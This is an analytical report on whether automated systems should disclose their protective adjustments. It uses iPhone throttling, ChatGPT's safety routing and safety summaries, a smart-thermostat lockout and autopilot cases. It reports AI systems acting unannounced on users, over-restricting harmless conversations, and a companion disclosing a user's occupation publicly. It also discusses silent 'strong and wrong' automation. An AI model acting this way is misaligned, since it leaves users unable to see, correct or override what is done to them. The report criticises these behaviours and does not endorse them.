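# Should AI systems make their routine protective adjustments visible to the people affected?

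## What a protective adjustment is and what making it visible means

Many automated systems lower risks by making small changes that nobody asked for at the time. For example, a utility's software turns up thermostats on a hot afternoon, an insulin pump holds back a dose, and a chatbot service routes a message to a more cautious model. Often the people affected do not notice. The organisations that run these systems have to decide how much of this to let them see.

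The iPhone's charging routine is a simple example. A phone battery wears out faster if it spends a lot of time full, so an iPhone plugged in overnight may pause at 80 percent and finish charging later. According to Apple's *About Charge Limit and Optimized Battery Charging on iPhone*, machine-learning software on the phone learns the owner's habits and pauses charging only when it predicts that the phone will be plugged in for a long time. The software needs at least 14 days to learn those habits, and at least nine charges of five hours or more in one place, before it can pause charging. The feature is on by default. During a pause, a message on the lock screen shows when the phone will be full, and an owner who needs it sooner can press the message and tap "Charge Now".

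Apple handled a similar adjustment very differently. In January 2017 it released an update, iOS 10.2.1, that slowed down some iPhones to prevent them from switching off without warning, which can happen when a weak battery fails to deliver enough power at a busy moment. According to MacRumors' *What to Know About Apple Slowing Down iPhones to Prevent Unexpected Shutdowns* (2018), the software checked the phone's temperature, its charge and the battery's impedance (roughly, its electrical resistance), and capped the processor's speed when the readings met certain criteria. Apple introduced this quietly, so owners saw a slow phone and no reason for it. Some people decided that Apple was pushing them to buy new phones, and a few sued. Apple apologised in December 2017, according to Nusca's *Apple Responds to iPhone Battery Controversy* (2017). It denied that this was its motive, cut the price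 of a replacement battery from $79 to $29 and promised owners more information about their battery's condition.

Apple described the software that slowed its phones as rule-based, with no machine learning, but that made no difference to what the owner could see. The episode also doesn't clearly show how people react to secrecy, because they disliked having slower phones too.

### What counts as a protective adjustment

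A protective adjustment is a change that an automated system makes on its own to lower a risk, as part of normal operation.

"On its own" rules out recommendations. An iPhone owner, for example, may also see a suggestion to set a permanent charge limit of 95 percent, which takes effect only if the owner accepts it. "As part of normal operation" rules out emergency shutdowns. Apple's *If your iPhone or iPad gets too hot or too cold* lists what an overheating phone does: charging slows or stops, the display dims, the radios drop to low power, and games run at lower frame rates. Those are all adjustments, and the owner can keep using the phone. Above a certain temperature, the phone goes into a shutdown that the owner can hardly miss, because a warning screen replaces everything else and the phone may be usable only for emergency calls.

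Refusals are also harder to miss than adjustments. When a system refuses a request, the person doesn't get what they asked for, so they know something happened, even if they don't know why. After an adjustment, the person usually still gets some version of what they wanted, such as a dimmer screen or an answer from a different model. An adjustment can lead to a refusal. For example, a bank's software might lower a customer's credit limit, and a shop's terminal might decline the card a month later. The customer may not learn about the lower limit until then.

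Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a well-known scale of automation in 1978, which Shneiderman (2020) reprints in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At the low levels, the computer only offers options. At level 6, it gives a person limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7, it acts and then has to inform the person. At level 8, it informs only a person who asks, and at level 9, it informs people only if it "decides to". Levels 7 to 9 differ only in whether people find out what the computer did. Shneiderman dislikes the scale because it implies that more automation must mean less human control. The charging hold supports his objection a little, since it is fully automatic but a person can end it with one tap.

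### Whose good the adjustment serves

Some adjustments protect the very person whose phone, money or body they change. These invite the charge of paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin sets out three conditions for saying that one party, X, acts paternalistically towards another, Y:

1. What X does (or omits to do) interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
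2. X does it without Y's consent.
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest. He imagines a father who distrusts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the child's interest. It is unclear whether the father has interfered with anyone's liberty, and it is just as hard to say whether the charging hold does. On most nights the phone is full by morning and the owner has lost nothing. But if the owner leaves for the airport at four in the morning with 80 percent, the hold has left them with less charge than they would otherwise have had, and Apple cannot know in advance which night that will be.

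The second condition matters most for visibility. Dworkin points out that a person may neither consent nor object, for instance because he is unaware of what is happening to him. An adjustment can therefore be paternalistic without overruling anything the person has said. Silent paternalism means limiting a person's choices for that person's own good without consent or notice.

The third condition mentions belief, and software presumably has no beliefs. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, therefore revises it slightly to count a system as paternalistic if it behaves as if it had a notion of what is good for the user and works towards it. He then argues that the AI app itself becomes the paternalist, much as an older child does when their parents tell them to look after a younger one. That is debatable, and even in the analogy the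 parents may remain responsible. This report treats the provider (the organisation that runs the system and answers for it) as the one that decides what to show.

Many adjustments protect someone or something other than the person they act on. Collision-avoidance software that slows a car protects the people in the car ahead, thermostat control protects the electricity grid, and a cut in a credit limit protects the bank. An adjustment is paternalistic towards the person it acts on only if it aims at that person's good. A household that sits in a warmer room for the sake of the grid may have a complaint, but not one about paternalism. Dworkin describes an "impure" kind of paternalism, in which the state stops manufacturers from making cigarettes in order to protect smokers, but even there the ban aims at the smokers' own good.

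Adjustments that aren't paternalistic can call for notice too. If anything, the bank's customer needs it more than the phone's owner does, because the bank gains from the cut and the customer may well lose.

Adjustments often benefit several parties. The braking car also protects its own driver. The 2017 slowdown spared owners sudden shutdowns, and presumably spared Apple some complaints and battery replacements. If the word "only" in the third condition is read strictly, almost no company's adjustments would count as paternalistic, because a company almost always benefits from protecting its customers. Dworkin asks whether the word is too strong. It seems better to treat an adjustment as paternalistic to the extent that it aims at the affected person's good, and to record every beneficiary, including the provider.

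Protective adjustments also raise the question of who decides what is good for the person. Dworkin separates weak paternalism, which interferes only with poor means to ends the person already has, from strong paternalism, which interferes with the ends themselves. For an owner who wants a battery to last four years, the charging hold is weak paternalism at most. An owner who replaces the phone every autumn may not care about battery wear, and then the hold serves someone else's idea of how to use a phone sensibly. London and Heidari (2023) similarly argue in *Beneficent Intelligence* that an AI system assists people when it helps them advance their own plans, and that well-intentioned actions that miss those plans can amount to unjustified paternalism. *Positive Alignment* (2026) names individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates for defining flourishing,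 but leaves open which of them has the standing to do so.

### Who needs to know

The affected person is the one whose money, body, home, service or choices the adjustment changes. They mostly need to know what changed, for how long, and what to do about it.

Operators, such as pilots and clinicians, supervise a system and may have to take over from it, so they need to know what it has been doing. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that the trouble in high-risk industry was too little feedback to the people in charge, not automation itself. The Boeing 737 MAX is a serious example of this problem. Its MCAS software, which was conventional automation, could act on the reading of a single sensor. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed that MCAS could not fail, so the manual didn't mention it and pilots weren't trained to switch to manual override.

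Outside organisations may also depend on the system. A grid company needs to know in advance how a large data centre's protective equipment will behave, but not that one phone paused charging at 80 percent. Auditors need the complete record, including the adjustments that nobody noticed. Shneiderman recommends audit trails modelled on aircraft flight recorders, so that reviewers can study near misses as well as failures. For the charging hold, an auditor might want to know how often owners unplugged before the hold ended, which no single owner could work out or needs to know.

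One person can belong to two of these audiences. For example, someone who wears an automated insulin pump is the person affected and is often also the operator.

### Four forms of visibility

A standing notice is a general statement, given in advance, that a system makes a certain kind of adjustment. Apple's support page about charging is one. It doesn't interrupt owners, but it informs only those who read it. A standing notice also cannot be very exact when the adjustment depends on machine learning. Apple could have published the conditions for the 2017 slowdown on the day of the update, because they were fixed. The charging hold depends on what the software has learned about each owner, so Apple can say only that it will happen "in certain situations".

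An event notice fills that gap. It is a message about one particular adjustment, such as the lock-screen message about tonight's hold. Apple sends that message during the hold. Sending it beforehand would let the owner decline the hold, while a message the next morning could only explain why the phone was not yet fully charged. Some adjustments happen so fast that the notice can only come afterward. Shneiderman notes that airbags and anti-lock brakes act too fast for any human intervention.

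A status display continuously shows what the system is doing without interrupting anyone. For the charging hold, a small mark beside the battery icon would be enough. Apple does something similar when a phone is too hot or too cold to charge. Its *If a Charging On Hold notification appears on your iPhone or iPad* shows the message in the battery settings as well as on the lock screen.

The last form is a log of past adjustments that the affected person can look up on request. Here it would list the nights when the phone held its charge, and for how long. The screen Apple added after the slowdown affair was a step in this direction. Digital Trends reproduced its message, which told the owner that the phone had shut down unexpectedly and that "performance management" was now in force.

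Designers of privacy notices have a similar set of options. In a 2019 slide deck, Schaub lists notices shown at setup, just in time, depending on context, periodically, persistently and on demand, and separates those that block the user from those that do not. The parallel is imperfect because a privacy notice is supposed to come before a choice, while many adjustments are over before anyone could choose. But notices about adjustments would probably share the main failing of privacy notices. Schaub, Balebako and colleagues (2015) observe in *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices* that users ignore many existing notices because these are neither usable nor useful.

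### Notice, explanation, consent and override

People often expect notice to do the work of three other things.

Visible adjustments can differ in how much they explain. Dworkin distinguishes three degrees of transparency for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. A person may be aware of the nudge itself, or also of its purpose, or also of how it works. A phone owner who sees the battery stuck at 80 percent has the first degree. One who knows that the phone holds the charge there to reduce wear has the second. The third would take some account of the routine the phone has learned. A bare notice may offer only the first, which is not much use to someone wondering whether the phone is broken.

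Consent is a separate matter too. Owners agreed to install iOS 10.2.1, but they can hardly have agreed to a slowdown they had never heard of. Kühler gives the more general example of a friend you have allowed to influence your everyday decisions. You could still object if he hid options from you because he thought they would do you no good. Permission can also go out of date when the provider changes the system. Apple accepted something like this in 2019, when it promised the UK's competition regulator that it would notify users if a future update materially changed the effect of performance management (MacRumors, *Apple Pledges to Be 'Clearer and More Upfront' With iPhone Users*, 2019).

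An override is a person's reversal of an adjustment. Pallas and Spiekermann (2005), in *Technology Paternalism*, wanted people to have a general "right for the last word" over automated surroundings. Notice does not give them that right. An owner whose phone is too hot to charge gets a clear message but no way to override the adjustment, and can only move the phone somewhere cooler. A person can also have an override without notice. Apple's *Use Adaptive Power to extend the battery life of your iPhone* describes a feature that predicts when the owner will need extra battery life, then reduces performance and screen brightness to provide it. The owner can switch off the whole feature or only its notifications, in which case the adjustments continue unannounced. An owner who switches off the notifications has chosen not to be told, unlike one who never had the choice. The feature itself, however,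 is on by default on the iPhone 17.

A provider therefore has options between announcing every adjustment and hiding them all. Apple could drop the lock-screen message about charging and keep a log for curious users, or keep the message and give auditors the totals. For each kind of adjustment, a provider has to decide which form of visibility each audience gets, and for some audiences the right answer may be none.

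## Deciding whether the affected person is owed notice

The affected person has the most obvious claim to be told about an adjustment, but that claim may be weak, and there are decent reasons not to bother people with notices.

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether people are owed notice in connection with nudges, such as a school cafeteria putting fruit ahead of cake in the line. Protective adjustments often leave people less choice. The student still picks the snack, but when an automated system raises a household's thermostat by three degrees, the room gets warmer without the household choosing anything. So anyone who thinks nudgers should be open about what they do has at least as much reason to expect openness from the companies that run automated systems.

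### The publicity principle

In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed a test for political action. He wrote that any action that bears on other people's rights is wrong if its maxim (the rule behind it) is incompatible with publicity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, the test is hypothetical, so officials can apply it without publishing anything. It is also purely negative, so a rule that passes may still be wrong for some other reason.

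In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein endorse a simple version of the publicity principle, which they credit to the philosopher John Rawls. It bars a government from any policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its own citizens. One reason is that the policy may come out and embarrass the government. The reason they consider more important is that a government with policies it could not defend in public fails to respect its citizens and treats them as "tools for its own manipulation". Both reasons seem to apply just as well to a company and its customers.

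A provider can satisfy the principle by being ready to defend an adjustment, even if it never discloses it. Apple defended the purpose of its 2017 slowdown once the story was out, so the slowdown arguably passed the test during the months when owners knew nothing about it. To conclude that providers must disclose their adjustments, we need to add the premise that they are poor judges of what they could defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Luban, who thinks that officials are most likely to write policies fit for publicity when they expect actual publicity. That seems true of companies too.

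Even if we accept Luban's premise, only the policy has to be public, not each use of it. A police raid on the local mafia would fail if its date were announced, but that doesn't make the raid unjust. The encyclopedia entry also defends authorities that refuse even to confirm that a secret document exists, as long as the public can debate the grounds for refusing and someone checks how officials use them. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company could announce that it sometimes switches models for safety and does not always say when. The publicity principle therefore supports only a standing notice. As Hansen and Jespersen argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, satisfying the principle is not enough to make a policy acceptable.

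### Disclosing the type or each instance

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, drew the distinction between type and token transparency that later writers rely on. Type transparency means disclosing that one uses a certain kind of technique, while token transparency means that people can see each use of it.

Bovens imagines that subliminal images could change what people eat, and that a government splices pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme popular with people who have poor diets. Thaler and Sunstein object to this, and would still object if the government announced the campaign, because nobody could monitor it. But they accept cafeteria nudges, which a government can announce in the same way. Bovens concludes that the difference must be whether people can detect each individual nudge. A student who looks hard at the cafeteria line can see how the school has arranged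 it, but no viewer can see a subliminal picture.

Bovens requires only that a watchful person could spot the nudge, work out its purpose and raise the alarm. He doesn't ask for a sign beside the food explaining the arrangement, since these techniques "work best in the dark". Having experts detect the nudge with special equipment wouldn't be a full substitute. He thinks people care about being able to unmask manipulation themselves, and that this ability protects the minority who never voted for the policy.

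Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, agree that a notice for every nudge would be too much. Some arrangement of options is usually unavoidable, so the notices would be constant, and people don't expect a reminder of every law each time it applies. They want governments to publish a registry of nudges that people can consult and to provide some basic education about how nudges work.

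Much of this carries over to automated adjustments, with two differences. The first is that automated adjustments depend less on secrecy to work. A nudge works by influencing how people think, so it can lose its effect when they recognize it. A higher thermostat setting saves the same electricity whether or not the household knows about it, unless someone turns it back. So the main reason Bovens gives for stopping short of event notices applies only to adjustments that people would undo.

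Second, adjustments are much harder to notice in software, even for a watchful person. An attentive iPhone owner in 2017 saw a slow phone, but old phones are often slow anyway. Reading a chatbot's reply closely may not reveal which model wrote it. A watchful person can spot an individual software adjustment only if the provider has built a way to do so, such as a status display or a log. Bovens's middle position therefore requires work from a software company that it doesn't require from a cafeteria.

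Timing also matters. Ivanković and Engelen distinguish influences that people can see coming from those they notice only afterwards. For weighty decisions such as buying a house, they think noticing afterwards is not good enough, even if it happens only once. A customer who learns of a lower credit limit at the till is in a similar position.

### Power that people cannot contest

Another argument starts from power instead of concealment. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, which has nothing to do with the American party, a person is unfree if someone else has an uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices. This is so even if the other party never uses the power. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, calls the relation "alien control" and sets out the objection to nudging that follows from it. Applied to protective adjustments, the objection runs roughly like this:

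1. A provider that can change a person's service, money or home has power over that person.
2. Such power is objectionable unless the person controls it, either directly or through others who act for them.
3. People cannot control what they have no way of detecting.
4. So a provider that makes undetectable adjustments has an objectionable power, however kindly it uses it.

People can be in control without constantly supervising. Schmidt borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which someone who wants to eat less sugar gives their partner the key to the candy cabinet and can have it back on 24 hours' notice. The partner interferes by keeping the cabinet shut, but the person who gave up the key is still in control. A rider who lets the horse choose the path is also in control, as long as they are holding the reins.

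Schmidt believes that governments can answer the objection by making their nudges transparent and democratically controlled. Companies can be transparent, but their customers don't elect them, which is why he worries more about private nudging. For a company, notice therefore only partly answers the objection, and the rest of the answer has to come from an override, a realistic chance to leave, or a regulator acting on the customers' behalf.

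Most of the disagreement is about step 2. People who think of freedom as the absence of actual interference will see nothing wrong with a power that a provider never uses, and may not mind one that it uses well. Step 3 is also open to dispute. De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. For example, a woman who feels hot and turns the thermostat down has overridden her utility without knowing it was involved, because she noticed the heat. But she would have to know about the utility's part to leave the programme or complain to a regulator, the kinds of control that republicans care about most.

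### The case for saying less

Providers often reply that the person has already agreed. Bovens accepts a good deal of this. Someone who chooses to work for a company that openly calls itself paternalistic has little to complain about when it puts the healthy snacks at the front of the line. But the defence works only if the agreement covered this kind of adjustment and the person can withdraw from it. The owner of the candy cabinet meets both conditions, but a customer who clicked through terms of service three years ago may meet neither, and one person's consent does not cover everyone else in the house. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* (2026) points out that an AI system could check whether people have understood the key elements of a decision before they make it. General consent obtained that way would deserve much more weight.

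Many adjustments, such as dimming a screen on a hot day, are too small to justify notifying anyone. But small adjustments can add up, and the provider cannot always tell which ones are small, as with Apple's charging hold. Thousands of minor decisions may shape someone's week more than one major decision would. *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* quotes a warning that nudging by AI at scale could become "a kind of soft totalitarianism". That description is too strong for phone batteries, but the concern about scale is fair. A log with totals would address most of it without sending any messages.

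Many people don't want to be bothered. Ivanković and Engelen argue that because attention is limited, people have good reason to welcome influences that let them make minor choices easily and save their effort for important ones. Sunstein similarly defends nudges on the ground that they tend to make life simpler and easier to navigate. This is a strong argument against frequent event notices, but not against a standing notice or a log, which interrupt nobody.

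The most radical defence of secrecy is that people are better off not knowing. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he feared that most people would misapply a more complicated morality. A company reasons similarly when it hides a protection because customers would switch it off. It has to be right about what is good for them, that many would give up the protection if they knew, and that this loss is worse than being kept in the dark. Experiments can measure how often people undo protections. Ivanković and Engelen add that when disclosure weakens a nudge, this is probably because people see the nudge as contrary to their own goals, and that the weakening is then good, other things being equal.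 This is slightly overstated, since people also switch things off because they are in a hurry or have misunderstood. Still, it puts the burden on the company to show that its customers are making a mistake.

Sometimes the welfare at stake is other people's. Ivanković and Engelen imagine a town that paints fake potholes on the road before a dangerous bend, and they think the lives saved justify not telling drivers. This seems right when drivers reach the bend, but it is less clear why the town couldn't mention the potholes on its website. The registry Ivanković and Engelen propose would presumably list them.

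These replies do little to weaken the case for a standing notice, and the appeal to consent depends on one, as the iPhone slowdown showed. The remaining disagreement is over event notices.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that moves some ChatGPT messages to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained it in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. When a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system may switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle such topics with extra care. Switching happens one message at a time and is temporary. Turley compared it to how ChatGPT already sends hard questions to reasoning models, and said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

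The news site The Decoder reported that users got no message when a switch happened. One user, known as Lex, tested the routing and found that it often redirected harmless emotional or personal messages. Others complained that the routing felt patronising and blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

On paper, OpenAI's defence fits Bovens's position quite well, because the type of adjustment was public and a watchful user could check a particular instance by asking. In practice, both the public description and the checking had problems. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had first presented the routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", while Turley's later description included any sensitive or emotional conversation. People who relied on the first description would not have expected a switch when they mentioned a bad day at work. To ask about a switch,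 a user must first suspect one, and because the routing works message by message, the answer may be about the message that contains the question. Lex found that questions about the model's own persona also triggered a switch, which makes it even harder to know what an answer refers to.

The comparison with hard questions is also weaker than it looks. Users get more of what they asked for when ChatGPT sends a mathematical problem to a slower model, but sending a sad message to a more cautious model relies on a judgement about the user that may be wrong.

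OpenAI has since added adjustments that last longer. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a plan to predict whether each user is under 18, and to give the more protected version of ChatGPT to anyone whose age is uncertain. Adults could prove their age to get the ordinary version back, but an adult who doesn't realise they have been given the protected version wouldn't know to do this.

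OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about worrying things a user has said. ChatGPT can draw on these notes in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious concerns about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A person may therefore get a more guarded answer because of something they wrote in a different chat. The post does not mention showing users the notes or telling them when a note has affected an answer.

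In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, on what was then ChatGPT's default model, the summaries improved safe responses by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 percent in cases of harm to others. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, which supports the view that most people lose nothing. But the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes that users can't correct without seeing them.

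An event notice such as "We have moved you to a safer model" could feel like a rejection to someone in distress. A small label beside each reply with the name of the model would avoid this, and would spare other users from guessing which model replied.

### A locked thermostat and a trading pause

Xcel Energy's customers did get a message when about 22,000 Colorado households lost control of their smart thermostats for hours in August 2022, with temperatures in the 90s Fahrenheit. According to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*, Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's home and found a message on the thermostat about an "energy emergency". Customers could normally override such an adjustment, but this time the thermostat stayed at 78 or 79 degrees. Some customers reported temperatures as high as 88 in their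 homes.

All these households had joined a voluntary programme that paid a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year after that. Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, said that customers agreed to give up some control in return, and that an unexpected outage in Pueblo had combined with the heat and heavy air-conditioner use. It was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override the setting. Talarico said he had no idea that a lockout was possible.

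Nothing in the case depended on AI, and Xcel's staff may well have ordered the lockout themselves. The case is still useful because customers were angry even though Xcel had their prior consent and notified them of the event. Their consent to a lockout was weak, because after six years of adjustments that anyone could cancel, few can have expected to lose the override, whatever the terms allowed. The message at least told Talarico that the thermostat wasn't broken, and in a house with a baby or an elderly relative, that is enough to send people somewhere cooler. But he wanted control of the thermostat, and more messages would not have given him that.

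In June 2016 the automated investment adviser Betterment paused trading after Britain voted to leave the European Union. The consent argument is strongest here, because clients hire such a firm to make decisions for them. Pettit gives hired agents as an example of interference that people invite. The company might also fear that a message would frighten clients into selling, but nobody can sell through the firm during a pause, so a frightened client has time to calm down. The client with the best claim to a message is one who has placed an order and believes it has gone through. Someone who wouldn't have looked at their account that morning loses little by reading about the pause later.

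### Do people notice, and do they mind?

Some people complain when hidden adjustments bother them, as the ChatGPT users did. But *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit*, an online experiment from 2025, gives some reason to doubt that a company can treat silence as approval. Reactance is the urge to push back when someone restricts one's freedom. In the experiment, 137 people were asked to buy a T-shirt from a web shop while a budget app influenced their purchase. A control group had no AI influence, and the others got a nudge, a reversible restriction, an irreversible restriction, or a covert restriction. Participants gave feedback right after shopping, and again after reading about AI-supported decisions and how they can be paternalistic.

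The study found evidence of a "reactance deficit", meaning that people may have difficulty defending themselves against highly paternalistic AI. This is not so surprising for the covert restriction, since people can't object to something they haven't noticed. The five conditions probably had fewer than 30 people each, and much less is at stake with a T-shirt than with an insulin dose, so the size of the effect outside the laboratory is unknown. Even so, it would be unwise to treat a lack of complaints as consent.

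Larger surveys suggest that people care strongly about who takes the final step. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) asked 305 participants about 23 everyday scenarios in which AI assistants took varying degrees of initiative. People broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action, even when they did not see it as reducing their autonomy. In a related study of 272 people, *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), participants most often chose to delegate a task partially. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reports two experiments on help at work, in which anticipatory help felt more threatening than reactive help and made people less willing to adopt the system. Help also felt more threatening from an AI than from a human.

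These findings are more about control than about notice, and people can have one without the other. A 2021 study, *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, tested whether awareness and explanation changed how much autonomy people felt they had in eight uses of AI. For climate control, awareness made practically no difference (a coefficient of −0.003, against an average rating of 3.48), and explanation if anything lowered the rating slightly. For car navigation, explanation raised it by 0.26. So a provider shouldn't count on notice to make customers feel freer. The better reason to give notice is that people can use the information. For example, a driver who knows why the route has changed can decide whether to follow it.

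### Protective visibility

In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (November 2026) propose a way to distinguish activities that must stay open to the user from those that need not. They studied AI companions that keep memories, run in the background and send messages unprompted. They read the code and prompts of twelve open-source projects, some companions and some ordinary assistants, and interviewed ten women who had built or modified companions for themselves.

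Much of what the researchers found in the code never shows up in conversation. One assistant, Sentient, has code that holds back notifications during quiet hours. Another, GAIA, has only a prompt telling the model not to repeat offers the user has declined, so it could still repeat them if the model doesn't comply. To the user, both look like restraint. The companion app Miru records the user's responses to its earlier messages as part of a record of the relationship, and the researchers found no code that would show this record to the user.

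The interviews suggest that users need not see everything. One woman set up an email account for her companion partly so that she would not have to read its letters, and another rarely interfered with her companion's diaries. But the second woman stepped in when the companion revealed her occupation on a public forum. Feng and colleagues therefore propose "protective visibility", in which users need not review what the system writes about itself but can always inspect and correct the records it keeps about them, including its inferences. The same applies to any actions with consequences beyond the relationship, such as purchases and public posts.

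This division is sensible, and it respects the difference between choosing not to look and being unable to look. It also implies that users should be able to read and correct OpenAI's safety summaries, which are records about them and contain a model's judgements. However, a person planning to hurt someone would also have an obvious reason to read and change those summaries.

This is incomplete as a general rule for protective adjustments. Switching one reply to a more cautious model need not create a record about the user or affect anyone else, so it could fall into neither category. Feng and colleagues partly fill this gap by recommending that systems show which behaviours are enforced in code, which are only requested in a prompt and which are defaults. That would be a good standing notice. But everything they propose depends on the user looking for the information, and the ten women knew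 where to look because they had built or modified the systems. Most users of commercial chatbots have not, and they won't open a log unless something alerts them.

### When a standing notice is enough

A provider should give a standing notice for every kind of protective adjustment it makes, accurate enough that the adjustment would not surprise someone who had read it. For many adjustments that will be enough, preferably with a log behind it. The provider also owes an event notice if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

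1. Could the person use the news to avoid a loss, get help or choose differently, and would they otherwise probably miss it?
2. Is the adjustment harsher, longer or harder to override than the standing notice and past experience would lead them to expect?
3. Does it depend on a guess about this particular person, which they could correct and which would cost them something if it were wrong?

The notice can be very unobtrusive. It can wait if giving it at once would be dangerous, and it can leave out details that would help someone defeat a safeguard.

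When a hot phone dims its screen, the answer to all three questions is no. When a phone delays charging overnight, the answer to the first is yes on the rare night before an early flight, so Apple's lock-screen message seems about right. For Xcel's lockout, the answer to the second is yes. Xcel did send a message, but customers also needed a much clearer standing notice that they could lose the override. The answer to the third is yes for an adult whom ChatGPT has mistaken for a teenager and for a user whose answers have changed because of a mistaken safety summary, so both should be told. Since OpenAI can't know which of its summaries are mistaken, it would have to tell everyone whose answers they affect, except where telling them would put someone at risk.

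## Showing operators enough to spot trouble and take over

Operators who may have to take over during a problem need to know what the automation has been doing and how much more it can do. A protective adjustment can make this harder to tell, because it keeps everything normal and so removes the signs that something is wrong.

### How a correction hides a fault

In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot kept the plane from swinging to the right until it could compensate no further. Norman writes that the crew had too little time to work out the cause, and that the plane rolled and went into a vertical dive of 31,500 feet before they recovered it, severely damaged.

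The autopilot did its job for most of that time. A controller of this kind measures how far the system has strayed from its target and pushes the other way. While the push matches the fault, the two cancel and the result looks normal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autopilot can apply at most 100 units of correction and that a fault grows by 2 units a minute:

| Minute | Fault | Correction | Visible deviation | Correction left |
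|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| 40 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

Someone who watches only how the plane is flying sees nothing unusual for 50 minutes. Then the plane starts to deviate, and the autopilot has no capacity left to correct it. A pilot who switches the autopilot off at minute 40, perhaps for an unrelated reason, suddenly has to deal with all 80 units of the fault.

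Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already described this in factories and process plants. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, she wrote, so that operators don't see the trend until it is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She thought that getting worse gradually instead of breaking down, which people often praise in a system, was a poor aim for automation because operators would find the failure hard to spot.

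### Norman's fuel leak

Norman's other autopilot case ended better. A crew had levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer noticed that the fuel level in the number 3 tank was falling, even though he was feeding all three engines from the number 2 tank. The captain sent him to the cabin to look at the wing. Meanwhile, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot and check. The plane began to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the plane was about 2,000 pounds out of balance. The autopilot had been offsetting the imbalance without alerting the crew.

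Norman says that if the first officer had been flying by hand, he would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the others would have started looking for a reason. He suggests that an autopilot could similarly alert the crew when it was compensating more than usual, or more than when they first switched it on. The autopilot wouldn't need to detect the leak to do this, just as the second officer spoke up without knowing why his gauges disagreed.

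The crew had access to this information, because the autopilot turned the same wheel that the pilots use. Nobody noticed the wheel's position until the second officer mentioned the fuel. Norman later took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA flight simulator, and the second officer there also missed the wheel's position, even though he had read the original incident report. One informal trial doesn't prove much, but it suggests that a provider shouldn't count an indication as visible just because it is in the operator's field of view.

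Norman uses a 1979 crash to show that missing feedback causes trouble even without automation. A commuter plane was coming in too low on Cape Cod, and the first officer remarked on it. He got no answer, which didn't alarm him because this captain rarely answered. The captain was incapacitated and may already have been dead. The crash is a good argument that silence is dangerous whether a person or a machine is flying, but it doesn't show that human colleagues reliably provide the feedback that machines lack, since the captain gave none.

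Norman admits two difficulties with his remedy. The first is that in 1989 nobody knew how to build a monitor for faults in general. Any competent programmer could write one for fuel imbalance, but the next fault will involve some other system. Current AI models could probably make more sense of a strange fuel reading than the software of 1989 could. The second difficulty is how to tell the crew without nagging them. Norman thought the usual method, in which each instrument sounds its own alarm at its own threshold, was a bad one, and operators who hear too many alarms start to ignore them. An autopilot makes small corrections constantly, so a message about each one would be useless. The crew needs to hear about a correction that is large for the conditions or keeps growing.

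### When the automation itself is wrong

In both of Norman's autopilot cases, the automation responded correctly to a real fault, but automation can also respond to a fault that doesn't exist. Woods (2025), a safety researcher, calls this "strong and wrong", a label from his work with Sidney Dekker. The automation is strong because it has the authority to act without human approval, and wrong because its model of the world is inaccurate, so it does something that would be sensible in a different situation. If it is also silent, the people supervising it can't tell what it is doing or what it will do next, and they may not know how to stop it. Woods traces the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, and he expects AI agents to misbehave in this way as people delegate more to them.

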